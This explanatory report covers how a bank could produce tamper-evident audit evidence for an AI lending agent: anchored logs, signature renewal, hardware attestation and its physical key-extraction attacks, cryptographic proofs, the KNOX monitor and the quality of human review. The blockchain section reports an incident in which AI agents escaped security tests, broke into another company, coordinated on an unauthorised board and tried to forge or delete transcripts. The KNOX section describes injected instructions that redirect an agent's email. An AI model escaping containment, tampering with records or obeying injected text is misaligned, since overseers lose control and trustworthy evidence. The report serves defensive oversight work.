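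Cryptography can reveal that someone deleted an entry but can't prevent the deletion. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that prevention needs hardware on which nobody can overwrite data, such as writable CDs or paper printouts. Many commercial "write-once" products are ordinary disks with software that blocks overwriting, so an administrator with full access may be able to bypass the software. Somebody can also lose a true write-once disk or replace it with another. The bank should use such storage to keep its receipts available, and rely on witnesses to show that the receipts are the originals.

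### Anchoring the log on a blockchain

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, September 2026) proposes anchoring evidence about AI agents on a blockchain. Anchoring means storing a hash of the evidence in a place the organisation can't edit. The evidence stays in the organisation's storage, where an auditor can later hash it again and compare the two hashes.

Brömme was responding to an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from internal cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They also documented attempts to forge, edit or delete the transcripts. Evidence about agents should therefore also be kept where those agents cannot change it. An anchor would have exposed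 later changes to any message that the software had already captured and anchored, though it would not have stopped the break-in.

Brömme recommends choosing what to anchor on the blockchain according to risk. The organisation would immediately or individually anchor high-impact events, including human approvals, policy exceptions, data transfers and changes to what an agent may do. It could keep routine messages in local storage and periodically add them to a Merkle tree, anchoring only the root. Brömme's stated reasons are cost, privacy and avoiding a mass of irrelevant evidence.

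The bank would save little work by leaving receipts out of the tree, because anchoring one root takes the same effort whether it covers one receipt or 41,200. If the bank left out receipts that it considered routine, it could rewrite them without detection, and a dispute might depend on one of them. The bank should put every receipt in the tree and use risk only to decide how quickly to anchor it. An hourly root is enough for most decisions, but a change to the lending policy or the use of an emergency credential could trigger a new root at once.

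The order of hashes on the blockchain is not reliable evidence of the order of events. Brömme explains that transactions sent at the same time may appear in an order that reflects fees, batching or delays. If the bank anchored a reviewer's approval and the resulting letter separately, the letter might appear first, so the receipts need their own sequence numbers. Brömme also suggests that a monitoring program regularly check stored records against their anchors, and that the organisation anchor the reports of those checks. The bank could then show when the log was last checked.

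Brömme proposes an architecture but reports no tests of its performance or security. Brömme accepts that timestamps, transparency logs or ledgers with restricted membership could replace the blockchain, as long as the organisation states whom it has to trust.

Thousands of computers hold the same data on a large public blockchain. The bank would find it harder to corrupt them all than to corrupt one company acting as a witness, and the data may survive after that company has closed. Everyone also sees the same entries. But unlike a witness, a blockchain that simply stores hashes doesn't check whether a new root extends the previous one before accepting it. The bank could anchor two contradictory roots from different accounts, then tell the supervisor about one and the lawyer about the other. To prevent this, the auditor must know beforehand which account the bank has to use and check that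 account's roots in order.

A private blockchain that the bank runs with its suppliers adds even less, because they could agree to rewrite it. For a bank with a known supervisor, two independent witnesses that check every root offer more protection than a blockchain that only stores the roots. A public blockchain is more useful when the parties can't agree on a witness they all trust.

### Keeping signatures credible for years

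Suppose the bank signs the receipt for application 20931 in 2028, researchers publish a way to forge that kind of signature in 2032, and a dispute over the application reaches a court in 2034. The signature still verifies, but the court can't tell whether the bank made it in 2028 or somebody forged it in 2033. The same doubt arises if the bank's key leaks.

A timestamp from before 2032 would settle the matter by showing that the signature existed before the method of forgery became public. But a timestamp is itself a signature, so it can lose credibility in the same way. The bank therefore has to obtain a new timestamp, made with a newer algorithm, while the old one is still credible.

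The bank may have little warning. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the National Security Agency urged those responsible for the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

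Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

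The companies also said that the findings do not affect the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) post-quantum standards. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in those standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST seems to have meant research that Anthropic had already published, not the undisclosed findings. The public assurance about the undisclosed findings comes from the companies. Soghoian adds that NIST is reviewing its older standards and will soon publish earlier dates for retiring them. CyberScoop reports that the previous plan was to deprecate older encryption by 2030.

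If the weaknesses have always existed, adopting a new algorithm does not repair old signatures. The bank also can't tell which old signatures are doubtful, because it doesn't know which algorithms have the weaknesses. Hurst (2026) argues in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that acting does not require this knowledge. The bank can renew the evidence for every signature made with an algorithm outside NIST's post-quantum standards.

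Suppose the bank ran a pilot of the agent in 2026 and signed 10,000 receipts with an older algorithm. It could renew them together:

1. Check every signature, and compare the log's root with any copies that outsiders hold.
2. Build a new Merkle tree over the receipts, their signatures and any earlier timestamps, using a hash function that is still sound.
3. Include new hashes of the applicants' figures in the separate store, because the old receipts identify those figures only by hashes made with the old function.
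4. Obtain a timestamp on the new root from an authority that signs with a post-quantum algorithm, and give the root to the witnesses.

One timestamp then covers all 10,000 receipts. The fourth step may be difficult at first. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) writes that support for post-quantum signatures in certificate systems lags far behind support for post-quantum encryption of connections. While the bank waits for that support, it can still give the root to its witnesses.

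A timestamp from January 2027 shows that a signature existed by then, but it doesn't rule out forgery, because someone may already have been able to forge signatures without the public knowing. A root that the supervisor filed in 2026 is better evidence because the supervisor can rely on its own files without trusting any signature. Checking the log against that root still depends on the hash function being secure.

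New receipts need post-quantum signatures, and auditors must also stop accepting old signatures on their own. Valsorda notes that authentication is secure only once vulnerable keys are no longer trusted. If the auditor's software accepted either kind of signature, a forger would use the weaker one. The bank and its auditor should therefore agree on a cut-off date. The auditor would reject any receipt dated after the cut-off that lacks a post-quantum signature, and would accept an earlier receipt without one only if a witnessed root or a renewed timestamp covers it.

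The new signatures are larger but still practical to store. With a common setting of ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, a signature takes about 3.3 kilobytes, so signing 41,200 receipts would add about 136 megabytes a month. The bank could avoid most of this by signing only the hourly roots, but then no signature would cover a receipt until the bank signed the next root.

Post-quantum algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model in July, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No system in production was affected. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) discusses how organisations can replace algorithms while their systems keep running. The bank therefore needs to name the algorithm in every receipt, keep the software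 that can verify old receipts, and practise replacing the algorithm on a copy of the log.

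## Proving which version of the check ran

A witnessed log can show that nobody has changed the receipt for application 20931 since March 2028. The receipt names version 7.2 of the affordability check, but only because the bank's software wrote that number into it. If a failed update had left version 7.1 running on one server, that server's receipts might still read "7.2". The auditor therefore needs other evidence, and can get it by rerunning the check, obtaining the processor's signed report of what it loaded, or verifying a mathematical proof of the result.

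### Running the check again

Suppose version 7.1 allowed a decline when debt payments exceeded 35% of income, and version 7.2 raised the limit to 40%. The auditor checks the stored income and debts against the hashes in each receipt, applies the 40% rule, and compares the answer with the recorded result.

The auditor can detect the old version only when the two versions give different results. The applicant in case 20931 pays 45% of income towards debts, so both versions allow the decline. Another applicant earns €2,500 a month and pays €925 towards debts, or 37%. Version 7.1 allows that decline and version 7.2 refuses it, so a receipt reading "allow decline, version 7.2" shows that the old version ran.

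Suppose 3% of cases fall between the two limits. If version 7.1 ran for one hour, it handled about 55 cases, and there is a 0.97^55, or about 19%, chance that none of them fell between the limits and the auditor would find nothing. If it ran for a whole day, it handled about 1,330 cases, and the auditor would almost certainly find at least one between the limits.

If the rerun shows no differences, version 7.2 would have given the same results, so running the wrong version harmed no applicant. A supervisor may still want to know about the error, because the same faulty release procedure could later leave a much worse version running.

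To rerun the check, the auditor needs a record of everything it used. If the check converts foreign income to euros, for example, the bank must also record the exchange rate. The auditor should write their own program based on the policy document, because rerunning the bank's program would repeat any mistake in it. For a rule this simple, the program needs only a few lines and can process all 41,200 cases in seconds.

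A dishonest bank could use version 7.1 to decline the applicant at 37%, then write a receipt with the result version 7.2 would have given. The receipt would then show that the check refused the decline, while the loan system lists the decline as final, so comparing the receipts with the loan system's list would reveal the mismatch. To hide it, the bank would also have to falsify the applicant's income, which the auditor could detect only from a payslip or another outside record.

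A rerun is much weaker evidence if the check is a language model, because the model can give different answers to the same input. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model before the audit, so the auditor needs evidence recorded at the time of the decision.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Many server processors can run a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and blocks other software from accessing it, including software controlled by the bank's administrators. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. These processors also support remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what software the TEE loaded.

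Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define the roles in this procedure. Their document is RFC 9334 in the IETF's numbered series. For the bank, the main roles would be as follows:

| Role | Who or what fills it |
|---|---|
| Attester | The server that runs the affordability check |
| Endorser | The chip manufacturer, which vouches for the server's signing key |
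| Reference value provider | Whoever supplies the measurement that version 7.2 should produce |
| Verifier | A program that judges the server's evidence, run by the supervisor or a firm it trusts |
| Relying party | The supervisor, who acts on the verdict |

One exchange could run like this:

1. **Challenge.** The verifier sends the server a nonce, which is a random number that the server could not have predicted.
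2. **Measurement.** The hardware already holds the measurements from start-up, when each layer of software hashed the next layer before starting it. The last of these is the hash of the check program, which begins with 51c8.
3. **Quote.** The hardware puts the measurements and the nonce into a quote and signs it with a key that the bank is not supposed to be able to extract.
4. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. It then compares the measurements with the reference values. The reference value for version 7.2 begins with 9f3a, so the server has loaded something else.
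5. **Verdict.** The verifier signs a negative result and sends it to the supervisor.

The draft standard *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels for the verdict: affirming, warning, contraindicated and none. "None" covers cases where the verifier had too little evidence, could not interpret it, or malfunctioned, so the supervisor should not count "none" as a pass.

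The supervisor can leave verification to an outside service. In a review of Intel's TDX, Google writes that customers who do this "must ultimately own that decision". The bank should keep the original attestation quotes as well as the service's verdicts, so that a later auditor can check the quotes against different rules.

The nonce prevents the bank from presenting an old quote as new, but it dates the evidence only roughly. As Birkholz and colleagues explain, it shows that the hardware signed the quote after the challenge, but not when the hardware took the measurements. The software's state may also change immediately afterwards.

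A supervisor who starts asking questions in September cannot send a challenge to the server as it was in March, so someone has to send challenges in March and keep the quotes. The outside witness that receives the log's hourly root could do this by sending a new nonce each time. Each quote must then have been created after its nonce and before the witness received it.

These hourly quotes still have to be connected to the 55 or so decisions made between them. The check program can create a signing key inside the TEE when it starts, and the hardware can include a hash of the matching public key in the quote. The program then signs every receipt with the signing key. If that key never leaves the TEE, a valid signature shows that the measured program produced the receipt. Each restart requires a new key and a new quote.

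Settings can undermine this link. If the program reads the 40% limit from a file after it starts, someone could change the limit to 35% without changing the start-up measurement. The bank should build the limit into the measured program, or have that program calculate the rules hash included in each receipt.

### Why the regulator also needs source code and a reproducible build

A matching measurement shows that the server loaded the program behind the reference value, but not what that program does. If the bank writes its own rules and supplies its own reference value, a match shows only that the bank ran the program it chose. That program could contain a line that skips the check for loans under €1,000.

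An auditor can find such a line by reading the source code, but servers run a compiled version of the program. The auditor therefore has to compile the source, calculate the compiled program's measurement, and compare it with the one in the quote. This works only with a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible because they include the time of compilation or use whichever version of a software library is newest that day.

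*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) solves this by publishing the base image (the operating system and programs that the TEE loads), the scripts that build it, and the hashes. Anyone can then rebuild the image and inspect it. A bank that doesn't want to publish its lending rules can instead give the source and scripts to the supervisor, who can rebuild the program privately and confirm the reference value.

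An auditor can realistically read a few hundred lines of policy code but not a whole operating system, so they will probably have to accept the suppliers' reference values for the firmware and operating system. The bank can limit what it asks the auditor to trust by keeping the software around the check as small as possible.

### Cryptographic proofs of computation

A cryptographic proof lets someone verify that a calculation gave a certain result without repeating the calculation. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the inputs hidden. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching such proofs to the actions of AI agents.

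The method turns a policy into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false:

- To test whether two numbers are equal, subtract one from the other and square the result.
- To require two conditions together, add their values. The sum is zero only if both are zero.
- To accept either of two conditions, multiply their values. The product is zero if at least one is zero.
- To test whether a number lies within a limit, use 0 if it does and 1 if it does not.

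Suppose the bank must prove that it used the income fixed by the hash in the receipt, and that debt payments exceeded 40% of that income. In case 20931, the hash fixed an income of €2,400, the bank used the same figure, and debt payments exceeded the limit. The total is (2,400 − 2,400)² + 0 = 0, so both conditions hold. If the hash had fixed an income of €3,400 and the bank had used €2,400, the total would be (2,400 − 3,400)² + 0 = 1,000,000, and the bank could not produce a valid proof, except with negligible probability.

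The software turns the whole calculation into polynomial equations and produces a short proof that they hold. The loan system could block any decline that lacked such a proof, so the bank would have to run the calculation before a decline took effect. A consumer organisation could also verify the proofs for all 41,200 decisions without learning anybody's income.

Gabbay points out that this kind of proof doesn't show that the formal policy is the right one. If a programmer had written 4% instead of 40%, the proofs would still be valid.

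The computation needed for a proof depends mainly on the size of the calculation being proved. The affordability rule needs only a few arithmetic operations, but proving that the figures match their hashes takes more computation. A language model with eight billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion operations for each token, or piece of a word, it produces. Schnabl and colleagues describe proofs of model inference as "orders of magnitude slower", but don't give a time.

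If a model takes 10 seconds per application and a proof takes 100 times as long, proving the bank's 41,200 decisions would occupy about 16 machines all month. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the model, the bank would need about 154 machines. These multiples are assumptions, and proof software changes quickly, so the bank should time a proof of its own check on current hardware before choosing this method.

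For a small rule, the bank gains little from a proof if the auditor may see the applicants' figures, because a rerun answers the same question more cheaply. The methods differ in which problems they reveal:

| Problem | Rerunning the check | Remote attestation | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7.1 ran and gave a different result | Detected | Detected | Detected, because no valid proof exists |
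| Version 7.1 ran and gave the same result | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| The approved program contains a mistake | Detected where the auditor's own program gives a different result | Missed, unless someone finds it in the source | Detected where the result breaks the formal policy |
| The recorded income is false | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Someone has extracted the hardware's signing key | No effect | Forged quotes pass | No effect |

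### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* applies remote attestation to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for testing AI models. A company may not want to share its model with an auditor, who may not want to share the test questions. Each can instead encrypt its material and send it to a TEE that neither controls.

The design has three steps. In the optional first step, the TEE compresses the model and publishes signed evidence linking the full model's hash to the compressed model's hash. Next, the TEE runs the auditor's code and publishes a signed record of the score with hashes of the model, the code and the questions. Finally, when people use the model, the TEE confirms that the model's hash matches the audited one and returns each answer with signed evidence linking it to the model, the question and the audit score.

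Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% inside the TEE, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a graphics processor (GPU).

The TEE could not use a GPU, so it produced only 1.84 tokens a second, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The GPU produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000, which makes the TEE about 48 times as expensive. Schnabl and colleagues give 21.7 in their introduction, but according to their price table, that is the cost ratio between an ordinary processor without a TEE and the GPU.

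The bank could use this design to show that the model that assessed application 20931 was the one the auditor had tested. But a good average score does not show that the model followed the lending policy in that case, or that any check ran on its answer.

### KNOX

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) go further with *KNOX*, which produces evidence about each action an agent takes. They designed it for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI systems under supervision before putting them on the market. The AI Act requires each EU member state to set up at least one sandbox. KNOX runs the agent in an Intel TEE and its models on an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with its own TEE.

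KNOX divides the agent into a planner and an executor. The planner sees only the user's request and writes a policy manifest before work begins. For a request to summarise a report and email it to an auditor, the manifest would list running a summarising command on the report, then sending an email to the auditor's address. The manifest also lists the laws that apply, conditions for stopping, and the system calls the task needs (requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or a network connection). The TEE signs the manifest together with the inputs used to write it, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive one.

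The executor carries out the plan and may read untrusted text while doing so. Every tool request it makes must pass through a monitor inside the TEE, following the old rule that a reference monitor must always run. The monitor compares the hash of each request with the hash of the next planned step. If a hidden instruction in the report leads the agent to email someone else, the changed address produces a different hash, and the monitor blocks the email. The monitor applies similarly exact rules to system calls and stop conditions.

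The monitor uses a language model to judge whether a disclosure breaks the GDPR or HIPAA, the US law on health privacy, because exact rules cannot decide this. It describes the action to the model by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and purpose. For example, a hospital's agent might lawfully send a patient's results to an insurer for payment but not to a marketing company.

The monitor records each request, check, result, block and interruption as a node in an execution graph. A hash chain covers the content and order of the nodes, and another hash covers how they connect, which matters when several agents work in parallel. One quote contains both hashes, so it covers the whole graph. A regulator can later verify the quote, recalculate the hashes, confirm which models ran, and compare each permitted request with the manifest. This comparison reruns the exact checks, but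 for the language model's judgements the regulator can only confirm which model gave which answer.

The researchers based their test set on InjecAgent, an existing collection of attacks that use hidden instructions to mislead an agent. They turned its 333 tools, from 40 services such as Gmail and Amazon, into functions that return placeholder answers. For the legal checks, they wrote 75 compliant and 75 non-compliant cases that differed only in whether the recipient was permitted and the person had consented. For the other checks, they used 200 cases that the monitor should block and 200 that it should allow. They ran the cases with three executor models, in 13 arrangements of up to six tasks and six agents.

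**Results.** The exact checks made no mistakes with any model or arrangement. This is what one would expect from comparing hashes, so it mainly shows that the researchers built the monitor correctly. The language-model judge did make mistakes:

| Executor model | Non-compliant cases blocked | Compliant cases wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 7.5% |
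| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 10% |

The same judge assessed all three models. The researchers counted only cases in which the executor sent protected data, so the percentages may rest on somewhat different sets of cases. With at most 75 cases of each kind, small differences between the models mean little.

Hardware attestation took about 3 to 5 milliseconds for each graph. Total overhead stayed below 1% of running time, with a maximum of 0.7% for any single kind of check and 0.42% for all of them together. However, Duddu and colleagues don't count model inference as overhead, so the judge's own running time appears to be part of the baseline. A bank that added such a judge to an existing agent would notice a much longer delay. The overhead also excludes the slowdown from running the models inside a TEE, which the researchers put below 7% based on earlier benchmarks. That is still far less than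 the slowdown from the processor-only TEE in *Attestable Audits*.

### What would change if a bank used KNOX

Blocking too much does little harm in a sandbox, where Duddu and colleagues suggest that regulators use the share of blocked actions to decide whether an agent is ready for release. But in deployment, each wrong block delays somebody's application. If the bank used the judge to approve every request for a credit report, an error rate of 4% to 10% would wrongly stop about 1,650 to 4,120 requests a month.

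The manifest also requires the planner to fix every step and its details in advance, but the bank's agent can only choose whether to approve or decline an applicant after reading the credit report. The bank could use a manifest for the steps that gather information and then check the decision separately against its lending policy.

The bank could also destroy unfavourable evidence. If someone stops the whole process on the server, KNOX loses that run's record, including any unfinished attestation. So the bank would still have to match its graphs against the loan system's list of decisions.

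For each task, KNOX installs filters that make the operating system refuse any system call outside the manifest. The attestation quote covers the software that the TEE loaded at start-up and the list of permitted calls, but it does not show that KNOX installed the filters. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and propose adding a measurement of the installed filters in future work. Later in the paper, though, they write that verifiers can confirm that the kernel enforced the policy, which the present quote does not establish.

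The monitor can't detect system calls that a compromised tool makes from inside its own program. In tests on a set of 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented only 48% of violations of that kind, and adding the filters raised this to 100%. A regulator who relied on the quote alone would have no direct evidence of the protection that stopped the other 52%. Reading the source code would help, because the measured program should contain the instructions that install the filters and stop the run if installation fails.

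### Attacks by people with access to the hardware

A quote can be trusted only if the hardware's signing key stays secret. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could obtain such keys. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted them with equipment costing less than $1,000, from Intel machines that Intel's own verification rated as fully up to date. They could then produce valid quotes for software running without TEE protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting evidence from a different computer, and extracted secrets from a TEE on a recent AMD processor.

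With such a key, the bank could run version 7.1, or no check at all, and produce a quote with the measurement of version 7.2. The verifier would find a valid signature, a fresh nonce and the right reference value.

The manufacturers replied that they had never promised protection against such attacks. Intel states in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that these physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel's technical paper on memory protection (2026) lists only partial protection of confidentiality against physical attacks. Protection against physical changes to memory is partial in one operating mode and absent in the other.

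A software update is unlikely to solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption of current processors in this way, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. KNOX excludes physical attacks from its threat model. Its designers write that its security properties would hold once manufacturers add defences, which is a serious condition when the deployer has its own servers.

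### The bank's own servers or a cloud provider's

Birkholz and colleagues observe that a verifier may trust a device on its own premises more than one that somebody else owns, because physical possession makes attacks easier. A supervisor verifying a bank's controls must rely on machines in the bank's server room. The bank's staff can open those machines, and the bank would benefit if a false quote hid a violation.

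Remote attestation would still detect less powerful threats there, such as an accidental failure to install version 7.2 or an administrator replacing the program over the network. It is weak evidence only if the auditor has to consider that the bank itself, or someone with access to its server room, might attack the hardware.

If the bank rents servers from a cloud provider, the provider holds the hardware, and the bank would need help from someone there to extract a key. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) treats the data centre as a disinterested third party, assuming that an attack on its own machines would damage its reputation. This is plausible for a large provider with thousands of customers, but it relies on economic incentives and offers no technical guarantee.

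*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) explains that an ordinary quote identifies the processor model and the software but contains no evidence of the machine's location. The bank could tell the supervisor that the check runs in the cloud while running it in its own basement.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). Each machine generates an identity when the provider installs it, and the provider signs a statement that this identity is in its inventory. The hardware then includes the identity in every quote, so the verifier can match it to the signed statement.

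The design in *Proof of Cloud* adds evidence from a separate security chip under the infrastructure owner's authority and can cover the software that manages the virtual machines, but it is harder to set up. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach think Intel's simpler method may be enough where contracts bind the parties, as they would at the bank. Flashbots, a company that develops TEE software, has added a check that a machine is hosted by Google Cloud.

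Both designs rely on the provider's inventory. A server removed from the data centre could continue to produce acceptable quotes until the provider updated its records or the signed statement expired. The supervisor should therefore ask for statements that expire quickly and find out how the provider handles retired machines.

| | The bank's own servers | A cloud provider's servers |
|---|---|---|
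| Who can reach the hardware | The bank's staff and contractors | The provider's staff and contractors |
| Who would have to take part in a physical attack | Someone at the bank | Normally someone at the provider |
| Evidence of location | Inspections, seals and a list of approved processors | A signed ownership statement matched to the quote |
| Main remaining weakness | Access between inspections | Errors in the provider's inventory, or collusion |
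| Applicants' data | Stay with the bank | Need protection from the provider |

The cloud also creates a privacy risk. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research claiming that a malicious cloud host can infer sensitive data from a protected virtual machine by observing its use of shared parts of the processor. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidance. The attack would matter less on the bank's own servers, because the bank already holds the applicants' data.

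If the bank keeps its own servers, it can give the supervisor a list of the processors that run the check, and the verifier can reject quotes from any others. An outside firm can seal those machines and inspect them without warning. This makes an attack harder to hide, but an inspector who finds a seal intact cannot be certain that nobody copied the key earlier.

For the affordability rule, the bank can keep its own servers and rely mainly on rerunning all 41,200 checks, because stolen hardware keys do not affect the result of a rerun. It should still use attestation to catch accidental version errors. If the bank adds a check that uses a language model, it will have no equally good way to repeat the decision, so it should run that check on a cloud provider's servers, with a signed ownership statement and a key that signs each receipt inside the TEE.

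## Showing that human review was real

Hardware can report which program a server loaded, but nothing comparable exists for a person's judgement. When one of the bank's 12 reviewers agrees with the agent, the bank gets a record signed with that reviewer's key. The signature shows that somebody used the key, but it doesn't prove that they read the file. The bank can record the conditions in which each reviewer decided and test whether the reviews catch errors.

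### What an approval record can contain

Suppose that on 15 March 2028 the agent refers application 21764, a request for €15,000 over 60 months, and proposes to lend only €9,000. A reviewer agrees. The record of her approval could contain the following:

| Item | In this case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Reviewer 7, logged in with a personal security key | Whether a colleague used her key |
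| Authority | May decide loans up to €25,000 and overturn the agent | Whether her manager discourages reversals |
| Information | Four documents available, three opened, with a hash of each | Whether she read them |
| Time | Opened at 10:14, decided at 10:37, with 11 cases waiting | What she did during those 23 minutes |
| Decision and reasons | Agrees, because the applicant's bonus is not guaranteed | Whether the reason came before the decision or after it |
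| Effect | The loan system released the offer at 10:38 | Whether she would have stopped a wrong offer |

The record should distinguish the documents that were available from those the reviewer opened. If she saw only the agent's summary, and it left out a second payslip, she could not have noticed the omission. The number of waiting cases also matters, because a reviewer with 90 cases left at four o'clock has little time to use her formal authority.

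The time of release should come from the loan system, not the agent. In the frameworks Khan tested, an action could take effect while the person was still deciding, and an agent's own log might not show this.

### Tying an approval to the exact action

An approval that says only "application 21764, agreed" would still look valid if the agent later changed the amount. The bank can prevent this in five steps:

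1. The enforcement point fixes the proposed instruction and computes its hash.
2. The review screen displays the amount, term and other details from that same instruction.
3. The reviewer signs the hash, together with the hashes of the documents and an expiry time.
4. Before acting, the loan system hashes the instruction it has received and compares the result with the signed hash.
5. If they match, it carries out the instruction and marks the approval as used. If they differ, it refuses and sends the case back to the reviewer.

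If the agent retries after a crash and proposes €9,500 instead of €9,000, the hashes differ and the approval is void. European payment rules similarly tie a customer's authentication to the amount and the payee.

The facts behind a decision can also change while the instruction stays the same. Suppose the applicant uploads a new payslip at 10:37, just after the reviewer signs. The offer is still €9,000, but she approved it without seeing the payslip. Because her signature also covers the documents, the loan system can detect the addition and return the case. The bank should limit this rule to documents and fields that affect the decision. If a corrected phone number also voided approvals, reviewers would get used to approving the same case twice without rereading it.

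This method depends on the program that draws the screen. If a fault makes it display €9,000 while the instruction contains €900, the reviewer validly signs an offer she never saw. An auditor can test for this by sending trial cases through the system and comparing the screen with the instruction.

When one agent passes work to another, it has to pass on the approval too. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose that a delegated task should never have wider authority than the task it came from, and that each step should keep an identifier linking it to the original request. The paper describes an architecture but reports no tests of it.

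### The Cigna claim reviews

An approval record can be complete even when the reviewer barely looked at the case. In March 2023 ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, reported on a system called PxDx at the health insurer Cigna. The software checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary. If it wasn't, a company doctor had to sign the refusal to pay. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files, and one doctor said 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

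An auditor can make a rougher check at any organisation without a timer, using a count of decisions and a staff rota. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. If she had worked 42 eight-hour days and done nothing else, she would have had ten seconds per claim.

Cigna disputes this account. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI. It says Cigna uses PxDx on claims for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has been treated, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before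 approving a refusal.

Part of this defence is reasonable, because a doctor can quickly see that a code is missing from a list. But a doctor who only checks for that adds very little, and the question is whether the rules required more. The patients who sued said their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling on whether the case could continue, so he assumed that the patients' allegations were true and made no finding about the 1.2 seconds.

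Records also determined who could bring some of the claims. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx refusal produces a specific letter, and that three of the six patients had no such letter. Those three had no contrary evidence, so the judge dismissed their claims about the use of PxDx. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that other insurers have also denied using an algorithm on particular claims, and that patients can struggle to prove otherwise. The bank could avoid this problem by stating in each decision letter whether a person reviewed the application.

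The case is still open. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed March 2027 for the last written arguments on whether the patients can sue on behalf of a larger group.

### Attentive reviewers also miss errors

A reviewer who opens every document may still give the agent's answer too much weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of this automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so no single figure will apply to the bank.

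*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. These figures do not predict error rates in hospitals, because the AI was simulated and a product that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably not stay in use for long.

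Training doesn't reliably prevent reviewers from being misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those who received answers with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received correct ones. Certificates from the provider's training course would therefore be weak evidence that the bank's reviewers can catch the agent's mistakes.

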